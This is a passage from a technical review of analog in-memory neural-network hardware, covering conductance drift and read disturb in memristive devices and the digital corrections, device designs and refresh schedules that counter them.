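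The designers train b and d before deployment. Their program starts at one second, increases the simulated time by 50 per cent at each step, and draws 100 random versions of the drifted network each time. When the average accuracy minus three standard deviations falls below a chosen limit, the program trains a new pair of vectors for that age. To keep the accuracy loss within 2.5 points over ten years, ResNet-20 needs 11 sets, which together with A and B take up 5.15 kilobytes. The calibration images used by Joshi and colleagues take up 7.5 megabytes, according to Dong and colleagues. In service, the chip uses a timer to select which set to load.

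The ten-year results are simulations with the drift model from IBM's toolkit:

| Network and test | Without drift | After 10 years, uncorrected | After 10 years, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 68.5% | 92.0% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 68.8% | 9.1% | 66.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 0.1% | 70.3% |

The headline figure of 99.77 per cent is a share of the drift-free accuracy on the easiest of these tests.

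Dong and colleagues made their own hafnium-oxide cells, programmed 200 of them to each of eight levels and measured them a week later. They also stored all of ResNet-20 in five arrays, read out the conductances after a week and ran the network in software with those values. Vectors trained on the drift of these cells brought the accuracy close to the drift-free level.

Since the same vectors serve every chip of a given age, they contain no information about how an individual device's conductance has changed. They can undo the change common to all chips, and they may make the network less sensitive to the rest. The correction therefore relies heavily on the drift model. With one device per weight, vectors trained on the printed version of that model, which has the wrong sign, would push the weights of IBM's devices further from their correct values. The timer is another weak point, because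 temperature and use also affect the conductances, so two chips of the same age may need different corrections.

Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, try to make the stored weights less sensitive to drift from the start, without retraining the network. Their method relies on how weights are scaled: the largest weight in an array sets the scale for all the others. If it is much larger than the others, they occupy only a small part of the conductance range, and an error of 1 µS changes them a lot.

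Their method mixes the weights before programming so that no single weight is much larger than the others. For example, a rotation can turn the four weights 10, 0, 0 and 0 into four weights of size 5, some positive and some negative. The sum of their squares stays at 100, but the largest is half as big. Each microsiemens of conductance then represents half as much weight, so a given conductance error changes the weight by half as much. A digital circuit undoes the rotation after the multiplication, so on perfect hardware the layer would compute the same function as before.

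The method also subtracts the average input from each input, then digitally adds back the average's contribution to the output. This contribution is computed from the original digital weights, so it does not drift. In two of the three networks that Karfakis and Gupta examined, the average made up between a quarter and a third of the squared size of the inputs.

All the results come from simulations. With resistive memory and 6-bit converters, the image classifier ViT-B/16 scored 37.4 per cent one simulated day after programming. The new method raised this to 82.9 per cent, compared with 84.5 per cent for the digital original. The language model Phi-4 improved from 27.0 to 72.2 per cent, compared with 74.4 per cent for its original. When the researchers programmed the arrays once and did not rewrite them for five days, the vision models lost at most 1.7 points, but the small language model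 Qwen3-1.7B lost more.

Even with the rotation, the chip still needs correction in service. For phase-change memory, the simulated chip measures a drift factor each time it is tested, as in global drift compensation. The rotation makes the arrays of one layer statistically similar, and their factors typically differ by less than 1 per cent, so a single factor per layer is enough.

Karfakis and Gupta also tested batch-normalization recalibration on ResNet-50. When they calibrated only once, one second after programming, accuracy fell within five days to 7.2 per cent on simulated phase-change memory and 42.7 per cent on resistive memory. Even with fresh calibration at the time of the test, accuracy was 5.2 and 13.5 points lower, respectively, than with their own method. Part of this gap comes from coarse converters, which recalibration was not designed to correct for. The steep fall after a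 single calibration shows that an operator who chooses recalibration has to keep repeating it.

### References that age with the weights

A circuit can also correct drift by comparing the weights with other devices that drift in the same way. This is useful for chips that store each weight in a single device. In IBM's mapping from 8 to 90 µS, for instance, a weight of zero corresponds to 49 µS, so the circuit has to subtract this offset from every device. It can subtract either a fixed number or the current from an extra column of cells programmed to 49 µS, which drift along with the weights.

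A reference column shifts along with the weights and cancels the cells' average shift, which a fixed offset cannot do. In simulations by Karfakis and Gupta, ViT-B/16 with its original weights scored 24.8 per cent after five days with a reference column and 0.1 per cent with a fixed offset. The choice hardly mattered (82.9 and 82.7 per cent) when they used rotations that keep a shared error spread over all outputs. With an ordinary rotation, which can gather the error in one output, the model scored 0.0 per cent with the fixed offset.

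The reference cells have random errors of their own. If the reference cell in one row gains 2 µS, every weight in that row appears 2 µS lower. Differential pairs avoid this because each weight has its own paired device, but they need twice as many devices.

The correction also has to match the type of drift. Phase-change devices lose a percentage of their conductance, so the circuit has to divide. In the toolkit's model of resistive memory, all cells lose the same number of microsiemens on average, so the circuit has to subtract. Karfakis and Gupta calculated the effect of applying a global factor to resistive cells with a fixed offset. After a day, the average precision of the weights rose from 4.1 to 4.2 bits, but precision at the worst conductance level fell from 4.0 to 1.8 bits.

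Floating-gate memory needs yet another correction. Its cells are transistors in which the charge on an electrically isolated gate sets the current, and some of this charge leaks away over time. In *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy* (2026), Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues programmed cells to currents between 0.4 and 80 nanoamperes, stored them at room temperature and measured them after 10, 30 and 60 days. In these cells the leakage raises the current, so a device grows stronger without being written to again.

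They combined two corrections. An adjusted read voltage offsets the average rise in current, and batch-normalization recalibration deals with the random differences between cells. The retention data are measurements, but the network results come from 500 simulated versions of each network:

| Days since programming | VGG-10, recalibration only | VGG-10, both corrections | WideResNet, recalibration only | WideResNet, both corrections |
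|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.3% | 92.5% | 77.4% | 80.3% |
| 30 | 86.9% | 92.2% | 70.8% | 79.6% |
| 60 | 59.6% | 91.4% | 45.9% | 78.3% |

Without charge loss, VGG-10 scores 93.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and WideResNet scores 82.1 per cent on CIFAR-100. Recalibration alone works for the first days and then fails badly, so digital adjustment can compensate for only limited change in the array.

The read-voltage adjustment in Brazzini and colleagues changes how the circuit reads every cell, so it is not purely a correction outside the array. Rivera-Sierra and colleagues hold that a weight exists only relative to a read protocol. On their account, the adjustment gives the network a new set of weights that is closer to the old one.

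### Editing part of a frozen model

All these methods change something after the freeze:

| Correction | What it needs in service | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Global drift compensation | A test voltage and a stored sum | One factor per crossbar or layer |
| Batch-normalization recalibration | Representative inputs, such as 2,600 images | A mean and a variance for every channel |
| VeRA+ | The time since programming | Which stored set of vectors is active |
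| Rotated weights | For phase-change memory, a test reading | One factor per layer |
| Read-voltage adjustment | An estimate of the average shift | The read voltage of the array |

On a digital chip, the batch-normalization statistics are part of the model, and a hash of the model file covers them. Recalibration changes the statistics, which changes the hash. Someone who recalibrates an analog network every month therefore can't call even its digital part frozen.

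Recalibration also lets whoever supplies the data influence what the network computes. Joshi and colleagues require calibration images from the same distribution as the images the network will process in use. Suppose a channel normally has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, with γ = 1 and β = 0.5. An output of 2 then becomes 0.5. If unusual calibration images give a mean of 6 with the same standard deviation, the same output becomes −0.5, and a network that passes on only positive values blocks it. A careless or deliberate choice of images could therefore change the network's computation without anyone changing a conductance.

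Global drift compensation avoids the problem because its test input is a constant voltage. But it relies on a sum of currents, which doesn't show whether devices have drifted or been damaged. If one of ten equal devices fails and its conductance drops to zero, the sum falls by 10 per cent, and the correction enlarges the other nine weights by 11 per cent, although they were correct.

Defenders of digital correction can answer that it changes few numbers. For ResNet-32, one factor per layer means 34 numbers, compared with 361,722 weights. Recalibration changes more, but at most a few thousand in a network of that size. The edits are also digital, so the operator can record each one exactly, with its date and a hash of the calibration data. With VeRA+, an inspector can examine all the vectors before the chip enters service, and afterwards only the choice among them changes.

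They can add that refusing to edit the digital numbers does not preserve the network either. Without correction, the ResNet-32 fell to chance accuracy in about 17 minutes. Holding those numbers constant while the array drifts is also a choice to let the outputs change, usually more than they would with correction.

This reply makes a convincing case for allowing corrections, but a log of them covers only the digital part of the network. Reloading last month's correction factors does not restore last month's network, because the conductances have changed since then. A complete log also does not show that each input still gets the same answer, since individual answers can change while average accuracy stays the same.

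The case is strongest for corrections that leave the operator little freedom. With an average drift exponent of 0.06, the correction factor for a phase-change array should be about 1.6 a day after programming, whatever network it stores. An operator can therefore set limits in advance and investigate any factor outside them. No similar formula predicts the thousands of means and variances that a recalibration produces, so an operator can only check them by testing the network again.

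## The view that devices can be made stable enough

Many device engineers prefer to stabilise the conductances themselves, which would reduce the need for digital correction. They treat each cause of change separately, because ageing glass, relaxing filaments and reads that disturb the stored value need different remedies.

### Leading the read current past the glass

A phase-change device stores its value in the size of a glassy region, but most of the read current can bypass the glass. *Projected phase-change memory devices* (Koelmans, Sebastian and colleagues, 2015) describes a device with a thin conducting film, now known as a projection liner, alongside the alloy. When the read current reaches the glass, most of it moves into the film and re-enters the crystal on the other side. A longer glassy region makes the current travel through more of the film, which raises the resistance, so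 the size of the glass can still be read from the resistance.

A write pulse has to heat the alloy, so it must not bypass the glass through the film as the read current does. At the low voltage of a read, the glass conducts much worse than the film, but above a threshold field (about 10 million volts per metre in one of the alloys they used) it suddenly conducts almost as well as the crystal. Most of a write pulse therefore flows through the alloy.

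Koelmans and colleagues tested small lines of alloy on a 2.8-nanometre film of titanium nitride. Over 1,400 seconds, the drift exponent was 0.0030, compared with 0.067 in the same lines without the film. The noise also fell to about the level of an ordinary resistor.

The circuit models in *Design of projected phase-change memory mushroom cells for low-resistance drift* explain the size of the improvement. The drift exponent of the whole device is proportional to the share of the current that still flows through the drifting material. Suppose that the glass has an exponent of 0.12 and carries 10 per cent of the current 25 seconds after programming, while the liner carries the rest. The device then starts with an exponent of 0.012 and develops as follows:

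| Time since programming | Conductance left without liner | Conductance left with liner | Share of current through the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 1 day | 38% | 94% | 4% |
| 1 year | 19% | 92% | 2% |

As the glass becomes more resistive, less current flows through it, so its ageing has less effect on the device's resistance. In *State dependence and temporal evolution of resistance in projected phase change memory*, Kersting, Ovuka and colleagues (2020) conclude that such a device does not follow the usual power law, because its drift weakens with time. The device in the table could never lose more than 10 per cent of its conductance, as long as the liner stayed constant.

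Real devices fall short of this. In *Projected mushroom-type phase-change memory*, Sarwat, Philip and colleagues (2021) added liners to cells of the common type, in which a glassy dome covers a narrow electrode. A liner about 7.5 nanometres thick reduced the drift exponent of the glassy states from 0.12 to roughly a tenth of that. The lowest exponents with a 4.5-nanometre liner, which conducts less, were about twice those with the thicker liner.

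The remaining drift also depends on the stored value. Sarwat and colleagues found that drift was lowest in devices with intermediate-sized domes and higher in those with small or large ones. They attribute the higher drift in small domes to leakage paths through the glass that compete with the liner. Kersting and colleagues identify another obstacle, the electrical resistance between the alloy and the liner. When this resistance is high, more of the current stays in the alloy, and small glassy regions drift most.

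The crystal also drifts, with an exponent that Sarwat and colleagues measured at about 0.028, which corresponds to a loss of 20 per cent between 25 seconds and one day. A liner helps little because the crystal conducts better than the liner and carries most of the current. Bruce, Sarwat and colleagues (2021), in *Mushroom-Type phase change memory with projection liner*, confirmed that the liner has little effect on drift in the crystalline state, and reduced drift further by combining the liner with a more stable alloy. In their tests on more than 1,000 devices, the liner reduced both the average drift and the differences between devices.

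A liner suppresses drift less well as the chip warms, because the conductance of the glass rises faster than that of the liner and more current goes through the glass. In Sarwat and colleagues' cells, the drift exponent rose by about 0.6 per cent per degree with a liner and stayed constant without one. The liner did make conductance less sensitive to heat. The activation energies they measured imply that warming a glassy device from 300 to 310 kelvin should raise its conductance by about 21 per cent with a liner and 30 per cent without one. This change reverses when the chip cools, but it is larger than the drift of a good liner device over a year.

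The main drawback of a liner is that it narrows the range of conductances. Because the liner always conducts, the device's conductance can no longer come close to zero. *Design of projected phase-change memory mushroom cells* reports simulations in which a 2-nanometre liner allows a ratio of 14 between the highest and lowest resistance. If the highest conductance is 25 µS, the lowest is then about 1.8 µS. The same error in microsiemens distorts a weight more when the range is narrower.

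The reduction in drift seems to be worth the smaller range. Li, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization of Projected Phase Change Memory for Analog In-Memory Computing Inference*, found that liners can improve accuracy both soon after programming and much later in networks with tens of millions of weights. Frank, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Phase-Change Memory Drift on Energy Efficiency and Accuracy*, report that the language model BERT can lose very little accuracy after extended drift if each weight uses two pairs of liner devices, with one pair counting for more than the other. This doubles the number of devices. Drift also saves a little energy by weakening the currents, and a liner reduces this benefit. Frank and colleagues put the gain in peak efficiency from drift at 3 to 15 per cent over periods from one day to ten years.

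### Ageing the glass in advance

Because drift slows as the glass gets older, engineers can also age a device before using it. Antolini, Zavalloni and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Acceleration of PCM Cells Time Drift Through On-Chip Current-Induced Annealing*, send a current through each cell as part of programming. The current makes the glass relax faster but is too weak to rearrange the crystal. The procedure ends with the conductance at its target.

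If annealing brings a device with a drift exponent of 0.06 to the state it would otherwise reach after a day at rest, then under the drift law it would lose 4 per cent of its conductance over the following day, instead of 39 per cent. It would still lose 30 per cent over a year.

Annealing reduced the average drift by a factor of at least 2.3 and the variability of the conductances by a factor of at least 3.5 on a 90-nanometre STMicroelectronics chip with 16 conductance levels. The lower variability is more valuable because digital compensation already handles the average drift.

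Antolini and colleagues then used these measurements in simulations of matrix multiplication. Accuracy fell by 0.8 per cent in 12 hours at room temperature and by 4.8 per cent after a further 64 hours at 85 °C. Adding drift compensation limited the loss to about 1 per cent, even at high temperature. Annealing slows programming, which matters little for a network programmed only once. But rewriting a cell with a melting pulse creates fresh glass, which would also need annealing.

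### Dissolving a filament instead of growing one

In resistive memory, how long a conductance lasts seems to depend on how it was programmed. A common method is to grow a filament with a current-limited set pulse. *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* instead describes hafnium-oxide devices that all start with a strong filament and are trained using only weak reset pulses, each of which dissolves a little of the filament. In the larger of the two arrays, these were 0.9 V, 600-nanosecond pulses.

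This one-way method works because each weight uses a pair of devices. The training program lowers a weight by sending a pulse to the plus device and raises it by sending a pulse to the minus device. It skips small desired changes and applies a single pulse for any larger one, whatever its size, without targeting an exact conductance. Most devices needed about 1,000 pulses or fewer.

To test how long the resulting states last, the researchers programmed 3,456 devices to conductances between 16 and 100 µS and stored them at 23 °C with no voltage applied. After 8 days, 94.1 per cent had moved by less than 3 µS, and after 90 days, 90.7 per cent, so most of the devices that moved further did so in the first 8 days. By comparison, devices programmed with set pulses drifted markedly more within hours.

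The researchers also tracked complete networks that sorted photographs of bears into four species. One was trained with backpropagation, the standard method, which passes errors backwards through the layers. Its accuracy had not fallen significantly after a week but was about three percentage points lower after one month and after three months. Another was trained with a method that uses only forward passes. It started at 88 per cent accuracy and lost none of it in two months. Its output layer used 12 units for each species instead of one, and the researchers attribute its greater stability to this redundancy. Each result comes from a single circuit, so chance may explain part of the difference.

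Those arrays spent most of the time unread. In a separate test, the experimenters read every device in a trained network every 2 seconds for 25 hours, about 45,000 times. The network's accuracy, averaged over 50 successive measurements, stayed within about half a percentage point of its starting value. For comparison, they rounded the same trained weights to six conductance levels and programmed them with set pulses and up to three rounds of write-and-verify. This second network started at 90.07 per cent and lost nearly three points under the same reads. The test set had roughly 540 images, so three points is about 16 images and half a point is about three.

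The comparison is good evidence for reset-only programming as a complete procedure. It does not show how much of the loss came from reading, because neither network was compared with an identical one that was left unread. The networks also differed in other ways, since one had learned on its own devices and the other had received rounded copies of the weights. The experimenters also read the devices individually, whereas He and colleagues found that multiplication across a whole array can expose the cells to higher voltages.

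*Forward-only learning* suggests a physical reason for the steadier states. A set pulse uses a strong field and a large current, and it can leave a narrow new constriction with its vacancies far from equilibrium. Because the current depends on that constriction, a small rearrangement there changes the conductance. A weak reset pulse removes a little of an existing filament without creating a new constriction.

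This is an interpretation, since the researchers did not observe the filaments directly. It also cannot be the whole explanation, because Erfanijazi and colleagues approached their targets with reset pulses too, and their intermediate levels still shifted considerably. The new experiment also used pulses below 1 V and thick filaments strengthened by three cycles of reset and set. Either may matter as much as pulse direction.

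The method allows only a limited number of updates, because each one lowers one of the two conductances, and after some 2,000 to 3,000 pulses the devices respond much less regularly. The operator can then record the difference between the two conductances, restore both filaments and recreate the difference with new reset pulses. A frozen network doesn't need this procedure, but it retains the imprecision of its training. The networks trained with backpropagation averaged 90.0 per cent, compared with 93.8 per cent in software.

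### Reads of alternating polarity

If reads in one direction slowly strengthen a filament, reads in the other direction should weaken it. Heidema and colleagues apply this idea within a single inference by reversing each input. A simpler scheme is to read many times in one direction and then switch.

Shim, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Investigation of Read Disturb and Bipolar Read Scheme*, tested alternating the read polarity on the hafnium-oxide chip on which they had measured read disturb. Switches at both ends of the cells swap the voltages after a fixed number of reads, and the current-sensing circuit must work from either end. The researchers measured how long they could apply 0.4 V in each polarity before a cell's resistance changed by 1 per cent.

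The time depended on the stored level, but the chip reads all the cells in a column together, so one schedule has to work for every level. They chose the schedule that suited the least stable conducting level, with 5.4 milliseconds of reading in the set direction followed by 1.4 milliseconds in the other. At 10 nanoseconds per read, that is 540,000 reads followed by 140,000.

In a simulation of VGG-8 on CIFAR-10, this schedule kept accuracy above 80 per cent for 1.36 million reads, 2.5 times as many as with reads of one polarity. However, cells at the next level up swung outside their tolerance, which made the accuracy fluctuate. Shim and colleagues then assigned the weight zero, which influences accuracy most, to the level that the schedule protected best. This extended the useful life to 3.26 million reads. The same cells had kept full accuracy for 20 million reads of one polarity at 0.3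 V, so reducing the voltage by 0.1 V helped more than alternating its polarity.

*In-Field Monitoring and Preventing Read Disturb Faults in RRAMs* (Xun, Fieback and colleagues, 2025), from Delft University of Technology, reports a larger improvement in circuit simulations that used a device model based on measurements. The simulated memory could fail after 8,000 consecutive reads without alternating reads, but still worked after a million with them. The accuracy of a network that recognized handwritten digits fell from 86 per cent to as little as 12.5 per cent without the scheme and reached up to 84.2 per cent with it.

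The memory works as long as it returns the right bit. The balance is also harder to keep in a crossbar, because a counter can record how often the chip has read an array but not how much voltage each row has received. The cells also respond unequally to the two read directions. Alternating reads therefore reduce the average disturbance, but the conductance of individual cells may still change, and the scheme does not stop relaxation at rest.

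### Separate paths for reading and writing

Rivera-Sierra and colleagues' argument applies to devices with two terminals, but extra terminals can separate reading from writing. *An Ion-Intercalation Memristor for Enabling Full Parallel Writing in Crossbar Networks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-terminal device that works somewhat like a lithium battery. One pair of electrodes drives lithium ions into a polymer layer, which makes it more conductive, or draws them out. A second pair, at right angles to the first, measures the layer's resistance. The write electrodes are disconnected during a read.

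Zhang and colleagues built two prototypes, with a programming path about 2 centimetres long. Repeated 30-second pulses of 3.6 V lowered the resistance of one from about 1 MΩ to 550 kΩ, raising its conductance from about 1 to 1.8 µS. The other held its value for five minutes without voltage, but over about 48 hours it returned almost to its initial resistance, because the polymer binds the ions only weakly and they diffuse back out.

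The separation may remove read disturb, but this device loses its stored weight within two days even when it is not read. Zhang and colleagues propose materials that hold the ions more firmly. They also report no test with many repeated reads, so their case that reads are harmless rests on geometry. The read field cannot easily push ions out of the layer, but it might push them towards one end. That would raise the resistance even if every ion stayed inside, because the depleted end would conduct poorly.

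The design also needs more wiring because every cell has its own pair of write lines, whereas cells in an ordinary crossbar share theirs. Zhang and colleagues accept the extra wiring because it lets the chip write all its cells at once. They have not yet built an array.

### Synapses with two stable values

All the methods described so far are meant to hold a weight at an arbitrary value. A bistable synapse has only two stable values, and it pulls the weight back to the nearer one. *TEXEL* (Greatorex, Richter and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip that uses this approach, with 180 spiking units and about 10,000 synapses. Each adjustable synapse holds its weight as a voltage on a capacitor. A circuit slowly raises the voltage to its upper limit if it is above a threshold and lowers it to its lower limit if it is below. In one measurement on the chip, incoming spikes weakened a synapse, and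 the circuit then restored it to its high value.

Like a digital memory cell, this circuit undoes small changes instead of only slowing them. But if a disturbance pushes the voltage across the threshold, the circuit completes the change. The capacitor also needs power, so the chip loses its weights when switched off.

Greatorex and colleagues designed each synapse to keep its weight without power by using two memristive devices, a plus and a minus, one with high conductance and the other with low. A comparison circuit passes a current to the unit only if the plus device conducts better than the minus. They have not yet added the devices, and the evidence for the memristive part comes from circuit simulations.

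Such a pair could tolerate a great deal of drift. Suppose the plus device starts at 10 µS and the minus device at 1 µS, with drift exponents of 0.08 and 0.03. In the earlier example, which started at 10 and 9 µS, these exponents reversed the sign of the weight in under four minutes. Here the two conductances would not become equal until the devices were 10^20 times as old as they were at the first measurement. The output current still varies somewhat with the ratio of the two conductances, so the synapse is not perfectly digital.

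This approach reduces precision and takes up more space. Each synapse stores one bit, whereas an analog pair can represent many values. TEXEL has about 150 synapses per square millimetre of chip, while NeuRRAM has nearly 20,000 devices in the same area. Part of the gap comes from TEXEL's older manufacturing process, its learning circuits and its support for many types of device.

### How slow is slow enough

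Apart from the bistable circuit, these methods slow the weight changes but don't stop them. A sceptic can therefore say that they only postpone the failure of the frozen network. Engineers can reply that a product only needs to last for its service life. Digital memories also have a limited retention time, and people still use them.

The reply is sound in principle, and for phase-change memory one can calculate how much stability it requires. The table applies the power law to four kinds of device over five years. It probably overstates drift in the devices with a liner or film, because their drift should weaken as they age.

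| Device | Drift exponent | Conductance left after 5 years, baseline at 25 seconds | Conductance left after 5 years, baseline at 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary device | 0.06 | 39% | 64% |
| Dome cell with a 7.5-nanometre liner | 0.012 | 83% | 91% |
| Film device of Syed and colleagues | 0.006 | 91% | 96% |
| Line cell of Koelmans and colleagues | 0.003 | 95% | 98% |

With a baseline taken after a day, the two best devices are projected to keep their average conductance within 5 per cent for five years. Digital compensation can remove most of the remaining drift. But Koelmans and colleagues followed their cells for only 1,400 seconds, and five years is more than 100,000 times as long. The projection also assumes a steady temperature and no crystallization.

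For resistive memory, the 90-day measurements are stronger evidence because they need less extrapolation, but they also show the limit of the engineers' reply. If 9.3 per cent of devices move by 3 µS or more, and the two devices that store each weight move independently, about 18 per cent of weights depend on at least one such device. In a network the size of ResNet-32, with 361,722 weights, that would be some 64,000 weights after three months. The network might still be as accurate as before, particularly if it has redundant units, so the devices may well be stable enough to preserve its performance. But they do not keep all its weights the same, and an operator cannot tell which have moved without measuring them.

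## The view that weights must be checked and rewritten

On this view, the frozen model is a digital file, and the chip holds a copy whose weights change over time. Only measurement can show which weights have changed, so an operator periodically measures them all and writes them again, a procedure called refresh. A hash can prove that the file has not changed, but it cannot prove this for the copy on the chip.

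Ordinary computer memory (DRAM) must also be refreshed, because its cells store bits as charge that leaks away within a fraction of a second. A circuit reads each cell, determines whether it holds a 0 or a 1, and writes the full value back. This doesn't work for an analog device. If a device has drifted from 5 to 8 µS, the original value can't be recovered by reading it, and writing back the measured value would make the error permanent. The chip therefore needs access to a digital copy of every weight. For ResNet-32, which has 361,722 weights, a copy at eight bits per weight takes up about 360 kilobytes.

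### Refresh by the clock

The simplest schedule rewrites the whole network at fixed intervals. Paul, Song and colleagues (2022), in *On the Mitigation of Read Disturbances in Neuromorphic Inference Hardware*, express its cost as

overhead = t_RPT / t_RPI

where t_RPT is the time that one rewrite takes and t_RPI is the interval between rewrites. The hardware cannot run the network during a rewrite. Rewriting is slow because the weights arrive from main memory through a narrow channel and each device then goes through write-and-verify. If a rewrite takes ten seconds, an hourly refresh costs 0.3 per cent of the chip's time.

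Designers have tolerated slow, energy-hungry programming because an inference chip needs it only once, according to *Current Opinions on Memristor-Accelerated Machine Learning Hardware* (2025). Refreshing the weights spends that time and energy again and again. For chips that compute with light, *Micro-electromechanical photonic integrated memristors* (2026) compares a mechanical weight that needs refreshing every 1,000 seconds with a phase-change weight that holds its value without power. The phase-change weight uses less energy only if it is reprogrammed about once a day or less.

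Designers of digital memory faced the same objection earlier. Yoon, Chang and colleagues (2013) pointed out that multi-level phase-change memory is volatile if it needs refreshing, and so loses one of its main advantages. They proposed using three levels per cell instead of four, dropping the level that caused most of the drift errors. An analog network uses the whole range of conductances, so it can't easily do the same.

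Wear also limits how often a chip can refresh its weights. *M2RU* (2025) reports that memristors endure between a million and a trillion switching cycles. A NeuRRAM cell needs 8.52 pulses on average to reach its target. If every pulse counted as a full cycle, which exaggerates the wear, a device with an endurance of a million cycles would last for about 117,000 refreshes. It would last about 13 years if refreshed hourly, but less than 12 weeks if refreshed every minute.

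### Refresh by counting reads

A schedule based on time suits drift, which continues whether or not the chip is in use. Read disturb depends on use, so a group at Drexel University in Philadelphia based its schedule on the number of reads.

In *Improving Inference Lifetime of Neuromorphic Systems via Intelligent Synapse Mapping*, Song, Titirsha and Das (2021) assume, based on measurements by Shim and colleagues, that a low-conductance cell can switch after 5,000 reads of one millisecond each. In their spiking version of the VGG network, the busiest synapses carry an average of 6.42 spikes per CIFAR-10 image. These synapses therefore reach 5,000 reads after about 778 images, or 13 minutes at one image per second, and the chip's weights then need rewriting.

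A read count is meaningful only with the length and voltage of the reads. Five thousand one-millisecond reads keep a cell under voltage for five seconds in total, as long as 500 million of the 10-nanosecond reads that Shim and colleagues considered. The voltage varies even within one crossbar, because the wires have resistance and cells at the end of long paths receive less. In a simulated array of 128 × 128 cells, Paul and colleagues found cell voltages between 0.40 and 0.57 V. The time for a low-conductance cell to switch ranged from 31 seconds down to 5.

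They divide each cell's switching time by the number of spikes the cell carries per inference. The smallest result in the crossbar sets the refresh interval, so one cell that carries many spikes at a high voltage can force a rewrite of all the others.

The 2022 study proposes lengthening the interval by separating critical synapses from non-critical ones. It examined the last, fully connected layers of five image classifiers whose weights could only be −1, 0 or +1. On average, 66 per cent of the synapses reduced accuracy by at least 1 per cent when their resistance fell by one level. The mapping program leaves non-critical synapses out when it calculates the interval and places critical, busy synapses on cells that receive a low voltage. This reduced the overhead by an average of 35 per cent compared with the group's 2021 method, which treated every synapse as critical.

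In the same study, periodic rewriting improved accuracy by an average of 25 per cent over leaving the weights alone. These results come from a simulator, and some of the networks performed poorly from the start. DenseNet with its coarse weights scored only 28.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, so drift could not lower its accuracy much further. The overhead figures are relative, so they do not show how much of a chip's time rewriting would take.

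In its 2021 paper, the Drexel group found that conducting cells withstand more reads than low-conductance ones, but in its 2022 paper it found the opposite. The formula that both papers use for conducting cells supports the later result. At 0.57 V, it gives a switching time of 0.02 seconds, or about 20 reads. If such a cell held one of the busiest synapses, the chip would need rewriting after three images.

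By contrast, the chip that Wei and colleagues tested usually reads at about 0.1 V, well below the 0.3 V at which its cells' conductance hardly changed. On this chip, a schedule designed for the Drexel cells would mostly rewrite weights that were still correct.

Any schedule fixed in advance also depends on the inputs its designers expected. Paul and colleagues took their spike counts from training images and found that individual units' activity varies from image to image. A camera facing an unusual scene could use up a cell's allowance of reads early. Counting each cell's reads would solve this, but Xun and colleagues estimate that the counters would take up about as much area as the array. They propose a list that tracks only the most frequently used addresses.

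### Refresh when a sensor detects change

A sensor can trigger a rewrite when the cells have changed. Engineers at Delft University of Technology have designed several circuits that do this since 2023. Yaldagard, Diware and colleagues (2023) describe the first in *Read-disturb Detection Methodology for RRAM-based Computation-in-Memory Architecture*. It monitors two spare columns of 32 cells beside an array that stores one bit per cell.

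One spare column has a single active cell in the conducting state. In the other, every cell is in the low-conductance state, and the circuit activates enough of them to bring their combined current just below that of the conducting cell. If a conducting cell passes 20 times as much current as a low-conductance one, 18 low-conductance cells together pass 90 per cent of its current. Reading slowly raises their conductance, and once each has gained 11 per cent, the two columns carry the same current. A comparator detects this and triggers a rewrite of the array and the spare cells.

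In circuit simulations, the detector fired when the ratio between the two states had fallen by 10 per cent. It triggered about half as many rewrites as a fixed schedule designed for the most heavily read cell. This saves a good deal of energy, because resetting one cell takes six times as much as reading a whole 32 × 32 array.

However, part of the saving comes from accepting more change. The spare cells represent a cell with average use, so when they trigger the detector, the ratio for the most heavily read cells has already fallen by 19 per cent. Those cells passed the 10 per cent mark about 600 million reads earlier, and the fixed schedule would have rewritten them in time.

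How far the ratio may fall depends on the size of the array. The circuit has to distinguish a column in which one cell conducts from a column in which none does, although all the low-conductance cells add a little current. If n is the number of rows and e the relative error of the column current, the ratio must stay above

k_min = (2ne − e + 1)/(1 − e)

With a 10 per cent error, this gives 8 for 32 rows and 29 for 128 rows. The calculation assumes one-bit cells, which have a margin between their two values. An analog weight has no such margin, so a 10 per cent change in it is already an error.

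In *Detection of Read-Disturb Effects in RRAM-Based Computation-in-Memory Architectures for Neural Networks*, Yaldagard, Bende and colleagues (2026) added measurements on real devices and used them to calibrate the simulation. They report up to four times the energy efficiency of periodic rewriting.

Spare cells may age differently from the cells that hold the network. In *Dynamic Detection and Mitigation of Read-disturb for Accurate Memristor-based Neural Networks*, Diware, Yaldagard and colleagues (2024) therefore check part of the network itself. Before the chip is put into use, software identifies the column in each crossbar whose low-conductance cells will receive the most reads. The chip keeps a digital copy of that column's weights, multiplies the inputs by them digitally, and compares the result with the analog output.

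If the two results differ, the chip first adjusts the thresholds at which its converter moves from one digital value to the next. It requests a rewrite only after using all 16 possible adjustments. At a read voltage of 0.5 V, simulated accuracy on handwritten letters and digits was 66.12 per cent, which is still a large loss but better than the 33.45 per cent of a conventional design. The added circuits increased the area by 23.6 per cent and the energy by 2.2 per cent.

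Xun and colleagues use a sensor to trigger a reversal of the read direction instead of rewriting the weights. The sensor is a spare cell in each row. The circuit reads it whenever it reads any other cell in the row, so it ages at least as fast as its neighbours. When its resistance leaves a set range, the chip reads in the opposite direction until the resistance recovers. In their network simulation, accuracy dropped sharply after about 5,000 reads and was 65 per cent during the recovery. With a spare cell that reacted late, accuracy recovered only to 80.5 per cent.

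They write that the exact resistance of a cell does not matter as long as it stays within the range for its bit. In an analog network, that standard would allow every weight to change.

### Each refresh makes a new print

Write-and-verify does not return a device exactly to its earlier state. *All-in-One Analog AI Hardware* (2025) models the remaining errors with a normal distribution. According to *Bayes2IMC* (2024), these errors in phase-change memory come from the randomness of crystallization and are larger than the read noise. Differences between devices cause only part of the error. *Neuromorphic computing with multi-memristive synapses* (2017) measured how much one device's response to the same pulse varied over 1,000 trials.

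Each refresh therefore gives the chip a different approximation of the same model's weights. If the errors from two successive writes are independent and as large as the 0.94 µS that Joshi and colleagues measured, the weights typically differ between the writes by √2 × 0.94, or about 1.3 µS, which is more than either set typically differs from the stored file.

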